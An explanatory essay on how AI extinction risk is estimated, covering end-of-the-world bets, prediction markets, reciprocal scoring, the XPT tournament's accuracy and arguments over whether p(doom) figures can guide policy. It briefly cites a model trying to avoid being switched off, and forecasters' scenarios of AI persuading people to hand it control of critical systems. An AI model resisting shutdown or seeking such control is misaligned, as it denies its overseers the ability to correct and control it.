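FRI chose the participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had all taken part in the XPT and still put the risk at 1% or less, so the selection excluded anyone whom the usual arguments had persuaded. People who work on AI risk recommended most of the concerned participants. FRI left out people with intermediate views, who may be the easiest to persuade.

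With only 11 people in a group, the median can also change a lot for trivial reasons. FRI asked about the two deadly AI incidents twice, once for a ten-minute answer and once with a more careful definition. The concerned group's median estimate of risk after such incidents was 37% in the first version and 17% in the second, so the same kind of event seemed to raise the risk in one version and lower it in the other.

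Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. Scholars can learn this by running an experiment together, but FRI's participants could only forecast what future evidence about AI would show.

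Most of their questions resolve by 2030, and FRI will then be able to see which group made better short-range forecasts. FRI says it is still an open question how much that result should affect trust in the group's estimate for 2100.

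## Can bets, markets or past accuracy show whose estimate to trust?

After two months of debate, FRI's sceptics and concerned participants still disagreed, and an outsider had no obvious way to tell which group to trust. Rationalists often suggest betting, because someone who might lose money has a reason to say what they really think.

### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work. Suppose Omar bets Ruth $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If he loses, he pays her, but if he wins, nobody is left to pay him. He should refuse the bet even if he is 99% sure of being right.

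The economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance, so that Yudkowsky could use the money before any catastrophe. Caplan (2017) explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even in the future that Mara fears most, in which people survive but are ruled by machines. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

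The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Let p be the probability that it ends by 2030, and r the real interest rate, which is the rate above inflation. Over 13 years, $100 grows to $100 × (1 + r)¹³. Yudkowsky breaks even if this equals the $200 he owes, multiplied by the chance that he will have to pay:

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2

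At a real interest rate of zero, the break-even probability is 50%. At 3% a year, $100 would grow to about $147 in 13 years, so the break-even probability is about 27%. At 5.5%, it is roughly zero because $100 would double in that time. Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Accepting the bet is therefore weak evidence of a person's credence. At a real interest rate of 3%, Yudkowsky's side is a good deal for someone who puts the chance of the world ending at 30% or at 95%. It would even suit someone certain the world will survive, if they would otherwise have to borrow at 8% above inflation. Yudkowsky also said, half-jokingly, that Caplan had never lost a public bet and that he wanted to use that winning streak to save the world.

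The result won't settle much either. If the world survives, Caplan wins, but survival is only about 1.4 times as likely under a forecast of zero as under a forecast of 27%.

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a much larger bet of the same kind in 2024. His opponent, Greg Colbourn, expected human-level AI within five years and thought it would carry about a 90% risk of doom. Grilo explains the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

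Grilo assumed that shares would earn 5% a year above inflation, turning €10,000 into about €12,000 by the deadline. To do as well from the bet, he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, and he expected 90%. Since he put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, nearly all of his doubt was about whether Colbourn would pay.

Default is a serious problem for these bets, because someone who expects to die before the deadline has little reason to save for the repayment. Colbourn looked into offering his house as security, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He could have locked up the repayment, but a person who has to put away $200 to receive $100 has less to spend in the meantime than if they hadn't bet. Yudkowsky has made this objection too.

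Several readers thought that Colbourn had made a bad bet even given his own beliefs. One pointed out that he could borrow the same sum and repay about 1.5 times as much after four years, instead of twice as much plus inflation. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income. He also hoped that risky investments would more than double his money if the world survived. But his main purpose was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, and he offered to bet as much as $250,000. Some readers objected that betting for publicity makes bets less useful as evidence of what people believe.

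In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Caplan's terms (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Because the deadline is less than four years away, the implied real interest rate is at least 19% a year. At a market rate of 3%, he breaks even if the world has about a 44% chance of ending before 2030. This bet is therefore better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's, unless Colbourn was again paying for publicity.

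Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This argument has some force against people who expect extinction very soon, but little against someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. That is about 1% a year, which lowers the effective interest rate on a 6% loan to about 5% and gives them little reason to borrow heavily.

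### Markets and questions that pay only survivors

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell tickets that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. The price is normally a rough guide to the event's probability, because anyone who thinks a ticket is too cheap can profit by buying it. But nobody would be alive to collect on a ticket for human extinction, so someone who is 90% sure of extinction has no more reason to hold one until the question is settled than someone who is 1% sure.

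Survival tickets do pay, but only after a long wait. Suppose the extinction ticket for 2100 costs 5 cents and the survival ticket 95 cents. A trader who is certain that humanity will survive would wait more than 70 years to collect $1, a return of about 0.07% a year, so few people would bother. The extinction ticket could therefore stay at 5 cents even if every trader thought the risk was zero, or fall to 1 cent even if they all thought it was high.

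Metaculus awards points instead of money, but forecasters who correctly predict extinction still wouldn't benefit from them. In January 2025, the combined forecast of 1,285 people on the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was 1%. One user joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability allowed, since it earns the most points if humanity survives and points won't matter if it doesn't.

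Not everyone follows that strategy. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If Metaculus weighted them all equally, the less worried half gave at most 1% each, so the other half averaged about 37%. Some were evidently willing to give up points that nobody would award for 75 years. An outsider can't tell which low answers are sincere and which are attempts to score well.

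Some users of Manifold have tried to design a market that survivors can settle fairly. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* would be settled by a poll of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences, asking what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. In one copy of the page, the market stood at 38%. One user asked how the market would resolve if its creator had died by 2100.

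Even an honest poll of perfectly informed experts would give an answer that was too low on average, because only survivors can be polled. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or a hard one, with a 90% risk. The risk today is then 45.5%. But humanity survives in 99% of the easy cases and only 10% of the hard ones, so if experts are alive to be polled, the problem was probably easy. Their average answer across the cases where humanity survives would be about 9%, so a trader betting on the poll should bet on 9%.

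The creator of a similar market, *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*, notes that people already have a strong reason to be accurate about extinction, because good information might help prevent it. That reason may well motivate many forecasters, but it doesn't depend on a market and gives no way to check who was right.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

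Betting is easier when both sides expect to live through the outcome. Caplan made such a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who will win $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044. Caplan calls it a "Feast-or-Famine" bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* because Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the economy but is undecided about whether the result will be good or bad. A win for Karnofsky would therefore not show whether AI is dangerous.

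In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a question with a nearer date, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano (2022) recorded the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and set out beforehand what he would conclude from each result.

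The stake was reputation. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, which means he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (16% against 8%). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (92% against 84%).

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard. Readers at first disagreed about whether this met the terms of the bet. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market on the bet, includes a clarification from Christiano about whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or the start of that year's Olympiad. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. From the beginning, its traders had put the probability higher than either man did. The price was 58% soon after the market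 opened, and then a trader who thought that was far too high bet it down to 40%.

Suppose an outsider gave equal weight to Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover and to a figure of 90% for Yudkowsky, for an average of 56%. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight would raise the average to 67%. Christiano originally suggested this change, but withdrew the advice after a reader called it far too strong. The reader would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%, which would raise the average only to 57%.

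The smaller change is more reasonable. Neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also guessed that AI academics would mostly agree with him. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning, the method behind current AI, would put the chance above 16%. Many of them presumably considered doom unlikely, so someone could forecast the Olympiad result correctly without sharing Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

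The result had some bearing on the larger dispute, because Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability that AI would go very suddenly from human level to overwhelming power from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their pessimism on expecting such a jump.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better question but couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end. Blake and Yael, the typical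 pair in FRI's debate, had a similar problem because most of their disagreement was about events too far in the future for them to check.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

FRI's researchers have tried scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two separate teams, and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) proposed using the method for extinction and similar risks, and the XPT did so a few months later.

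The method's inventors argue that it can reward accuracy, even though it seems to reward conformity. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. A lazy guess would be zero, a quick web search might suggest 100 million, and serious research would lead to 500 million. Any of these numbers would win if all three people gave it. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the research, and that anyone who does will reach 500 million, their best strategy is to do the research too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) describes the accurate answer as one that people naturally converge on when they expect each other to try.

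In an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, rewarding forecasters for predicting a superforecaster panel's answers worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to the panel. A third group knew that prizes would be awarded at random. On the main measure, the first two groups made almost equally good forecasts, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which also used each person's range of uncertainty, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for Brier scores.

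Anyone can look up recent oil prices and Covid figures, so forecasters who work harder on questions about them should move towards the truth. In the mathematical version of the argument, each forecaster receives a separate piece of evidence that is right on average, and more effort makes that evidence more precise. A forecaster's best guess about the others' answers is then the same as her best guess about the truth.

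This method fails if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, but both teams have read the same alarming essays and believe it is 20%. They will all answer 20% and get perfect scores. A member who finds a flaw in the essays and lowers her estimate to 1% will score badly unless she still answers 20%. The method would also reward both teams if they shared an estimate that was far too low.

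Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records should not expect each other to be biased, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. But the questions on those subjects resolved within a few years, and the method is itself supposed to help find out whether the same people are unbiased about extinction.

They have a better answer to the problem of private information. If a team has 50 members and each has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article can therefore assume the other team knows about it. This works for facts that anyone would recognise as important. It doesn't help someone with an argument that most of the other team will read and reject, which is the usual situation in debates about AI risk.

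In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the true risk of extinction when so little evidence exists. They also point out that FRI has published the XPT's medians. Participants in a future tournament can start from those figures and adjust them slightly, and the resulting agreement could be mistaken for progress.

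In the XPT, people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the other participants were, according to the journal article by Karger and colleagues. Reciprocal scoring penalises that error, though the error doesn't show that they misjudged AI. The same people made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence on their own side when they don't risk embarrassing feedback. It also fits people who sincerely expect AI to be harmless for a while and then very dangerous.

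### How accurate were the XPT forecasters?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check 38 of the XPT's questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. The groups had given the following probabilities to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests of language models. The last question was about the Olympiad medal that Christiano and Yudkowsky had also forecast.

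| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result achieved on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result achieved on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

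The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four probably came about because language models improved faster than either group expected, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They are modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

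Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A general tendency to expect rapid technological change would explain this without any special insight into AI, though different experts may have made the two sets of forecasts.

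Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering on their own subjects were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could easily explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. This supports using medians, but a median can't remove an error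 that nearly everyone shares, as the AI questions show.

FRI found no clear relationship between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. The 38 questions, many about things that stayed the same, measure skill poorly, which would hide a weak relationship. The participants were also a select group, so their skill may not have varied enough for a relationship to show. Still, the XPT results don't show whether the best forecasters are optimists or pessimists.

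Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because research had found them more accurate than domain experts. The later results don't support that preference, but they don't justify adopting the experts' risk estimate either, because the superforecasters' median for extinction was only a third of the experts' even when they assumed human-level AI by 2070.

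FRI will check more questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. If he has, that result alone will favour the experts' view of the pace of AI by a factor of nine, but it will be little evidence about whether such an AI would kill anyone.

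### Can a record expose someone who never goes below 1%?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a very long record could not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score.

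Their answer is on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration from a forecaster's record. But in their example F and G forecast different sets of events, so luck on ordinary questions, such as whether an event with a 60% chance happens, hides the tiny advantage F gains on rare events.

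If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. They give the same probability and get the same score on 99 questions in 100, differing only when the true probability p is below 1%. Suppose p is 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.009. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln 10, or about 2.3. F's average gain, weighting each outcome by its probability, is about 0.0067.

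In general, F's expected gain on a rare question is

p × ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99)

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1%, this is about 0.0025. Only one question in 100 is rare, so the mean gain over all questions is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The variance of the difference between their scores is also almost exactly 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

After N questions, F's expected lead is N × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the standard deviation of the lead is the square root of that number. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

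N = 1.645² ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 108,000

The formula assumes that the lead follows a bell curve. This is only roughly true, because just five or six of the rare events would happen in that many questions. Without this assumption, the answer is nearer 140,000. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score.

| Questions needed | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions |
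|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | About 100 million | About 100,000 |
| Brier score | About 1 trillion | About 80,000 |

Even 100,000 questions is far more than any real forecaster's record. Answering one a day would take over 270 years, and FRI has been able to check only 38 questions from the XPT. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, for records of realistic length, a good average score doesn't rule out a habit of exaggerating small risks.

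They go too far in calling the habit undetectable, because a tournament could ask only about unlikely events. F and G agree on nearly all the questions in the calculation, so those questions don't help to tell them apart. An organiser who used only questions on which F went below 1% would need between 1,000 and 1,500 of them.

Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, and the true probability of each is one in a million. If G were right, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In fact, it is almost certain that none will happen, which would be fairly strong evidence against G.

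Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage people to overstate small risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The estimate with the best expected score is the mean, 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because about 0.5% of such events will happen if the forecaster is right to consider the two figures equally likely.

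A forecasting tournament on unlikely events would have to use events that happen often enough somewhere for the organisers to know their true frequency, such as lightning strikes and rare accidents. Doing well would show that a forecaster can handle small probabilities when past cases can be counted. It would be much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk, which has no accepted reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

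## Are the probabilities too weakly grounded to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters' records are one part of a larger argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they conclude that governments should not base costly decisions on anyone's p(doom). The argument has four premises:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, with a tested theory or with personal judgement.
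2. No past cases are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
3. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate its probability.
4. Personal judgement alone cannot justify costly public measures to people who reject it.

They largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to researchers forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts in their own decisions. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, while a tipster at the Kentucky Derby does not, because anyone can ignore the tip.

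In 2026, with p(doom) suddenly in the news, Narayanan and Kapoor republished *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with a new preface. They consider the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They think it is generally good to put numbers on forecasts, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel, which has forecast AI catastrophes. They address their argument to the people who receive the estimates, especially policymakers, who may not realise that no validated method produced them.

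### Past cases

Some probabilities of death come from records that anyone can check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with John Graunt's work. In 1662, Graunt went through London's parish death records and found that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before age six.

Car insurers base their estimates on past drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that an estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer uses, but would still be accurate enough to set a premium. Choosing past cases is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a forecaster could treat a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan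 and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who used to work for FRI, replied that many serious risks have no clear reference class. She cited James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting a modern American presidential election from only the four held before the rules changed in 1804. Acton still thinks trying to forecast nuclear use is worthwhile, partly because it makes people ask how the risk would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

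Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, since they regard the lack of past cases as a matter of degree. Forecasters of nuclear war can at least study one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls. But Acton's example makes it hard to say where forecasts stop being good enough for policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a cut-off.

One of their readers suggested that a closer comparison for AI is the meeting of peoples with very different technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. The comparison applies only once AI is both more capable than people and independent of them, so it can't show how likely either condition is. Many conquered peoples survived, so it fits a permanent loss of control better than it fits extinction.

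Another reader asked what governments should do if a very reliable source told them that aliens would arrive in 20 years, but nothing else about them. Governments would have no past cases or theory to draw on, yet it would be absurd not to prepare. The example shows that a lack of past cases is no reason to do nothing. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, and it assumes that everyone knows the aliens are coming, whereas people still disagree about whether anyone will build the dangerous kind of AI.

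### A tested theory

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids even though no one has seen a catastrophic impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger ones. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact must be to darken the skies long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an exception among extinction risks, possible only because asteroids are a purely physical system.

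Attempts to do something similar for AI are much weaker. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain uses, and then making further assumptions about how much that is. Even if they are right, their estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such a system. Carlsmith's six premises don't provide a theory in this sense either. The multiplication is exact, but he chose all six probabilities by judgement.

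The pseudonymous blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending a pattern is risky even with plenty of data. The example is a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks were steadily less likely. Extending that trend to the death of the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years.

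There are good reasons to distrust that figure. The data cover three tenfold increases in the number of deaths, and the extension covers seven more. The exponent, which sets the steepness of the line, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the 50 years. Over seven tenfold increases, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion. A similar study of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful, because it would have far fewer deaths to work with and all of them would involve today's systems, which are not the ones people fear most.

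One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers also argued that to judge a policy, a government needs to know what the risk would be without it. This is easy for asteroids, because an asteroid's path doesn't depend on people unless they try to deflect it. It is fairly easy for climate change, because companies have little reason to cut emissions without a policy. It is hard for AI because, as Christiano argued, companies already want their products to do what customers ask.

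### Judgement

This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave it 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. The forecasters suggested, for example, that an AI might persuade people to give it control of critical systems, accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

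Even a better model would leave some guesswork. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that an estimate should allow for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. People can't calculate that chance from the model itself, so they have to guess it.

In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* made the objection more bluntly, comparing the exchange of p(doom) figures to a late-night student argument. It also reported the view of Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Someone can understand language models thoroughly and still be a poor judge of whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) joked that people who find the question too complicated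 can always make up a number.

Several of titotal's eight reasons help to explain why people's judgements differ so much:

- **No natural limits.** Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still tell that it is above ten thousand and well below twenty billion. A probability of extinction could be one in ten or one in a trillion, and nothing in the question rules out either.
- **False humility.** A man called Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes, so he thinks it would be overconfident to say he is 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He gives the eruption a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is 700 times too high.
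- **Biases in both directions.** A film about killer robots may make extinction easier to imagine and so seem more likely. AI safety researchers may like to think they are saving humanity. But people also tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them.
- **Copying.** If a prominent thinker guesses 5% for some new danger, others may start from that figure until it becomes the moderate view. A first guess of 0.1% might have done the same.

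Ed's mistake is clear only because geologists can study past eruptions. If he had given a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe, nobody could show that he was wrong, let alone by a factor of 700. His reasoning would still be bad, because knowing little about a danger doesn't make it likely or unlikely.

Hickman defends the numbers mainly on the grounds that they make judgement more accountable. Everyone makes claims about the future, and it is hard to hold anyone to a phrase like "negligible risk". She describes a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Each also considers a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move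 only to 10.2%. Their numbers show that they disagree about the near future as well as about extinction.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. The rule behind Carlsmith's revision allows people at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that their estimate will rise a thousandfold, but the sceptic gives this a 1 in 100 chance. Hickman calls the change tenfold, which would have been consistent. The slip supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said they would be "a good deal more worried". But consistency doesn't make an estimate accurate, and the worried person's numbers, which are consistent, could still be far too high.

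Hickman also gives the real example of a question Metaculus posted on 11 December 2021, which asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same period, one magazine reported that Russia probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a headline two days before the estimate reached 70% said it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The estimates were much easier to follow than the headlines. But this was a political forecast that was resolved within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting skill is valuable in politics.

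The two sides are closer on policy than they first appear. Hickman thinks the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than the events that could lead to a catastrophe and the level of risk they are willing to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts of AI's abilities and its effects on jobs and military spending, which would let forecasters build a relevant record. They warn that these questions need careful wording. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate-level exams, which is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

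### What a government owes to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and modify them. Some companies and users would lose much more than others, and officials would have to explain to those hit hardest why a speculative danger justified the loss. This claim is about what governments owe to citizens, so it could be true even if a forecaster's guess turned out to be right.

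Several readers replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. They have no past extinctions or tested theory to support that claim, and Hickman asks how large they think the increase would be. Their confidence comes partly from a broader view of the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. This is a carefully considered judgement, but reasonable people can reject it.

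Even so, the reply doesn't defeat their point about legitimacy, because they think only people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. For the same reason, they discuss at length why forecasters may exaggerate the risk, including the selection effects described earlier, but not why forecasters may underestimate it.

Other readers argued that a government can't avoid using a probability just by refusing to state one. Suppose a restriction would do more good than harm only if the risk is above 5%. A government that rejects it for doing more harm than good is acting as if the risk were lower. This is a good argument for working out what a decision assumes. But a government could also reject the restriction because it would be wrong to impose it without better reasons, whatever the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this second ground.

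Governments already act on contested judgement in other areas, which is the best answer to the legitimacy premise. One reader imagined that many national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons within a year at about 5%. No sensible government would ignore them just because their figure was unscientific. If officials could act only on beliefs that no reasonable person rejects, they could hardly have a defence policy. Democracies usually settle such disagreements through elections, legislation and courts, and the losing side has to obey laws even when it doubts the facts behind them.

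The premise also covers only the people whose freedom a restriction would limit. A mother who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing her children can reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible, and she bears that risk if the government does nothing.

Even if these replies are right, a more modest version of the premise holds: officials should give reasons that citizens can examine, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not such a reason. The accountability Hickman describes helps a little, because people can check whether the author of a published number is consistent and notice when the number changes, but they still have no reason to believe it. An experiment in which a model tried to avoid being switched off would be a better reason, and officials could present it without mentioning p(doom).

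### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that a single probability poorly expresses what people know about AI risk, but he would ask experts for more numbers. His method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory that separates ignorance from randomness.

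He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable answers to questions about the next roll.

| Measure | Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How strong is the evidence for a star? | One of the six sides definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | How likely is a star? | One of the three sides seen so far has a star | 1/3 |
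| Plausibility | How far is a star still possible? | Four of the six sides have a star or might have one | 4/6 |

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. Once a person has seen all six, the three measures are equal.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. For the die, with a star as the "catastrophe", they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. Two very different experts can then both say 25%:

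- **[0.25, 0.75, 0]** gives 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 25%. Belief and plausibility are also 25%.
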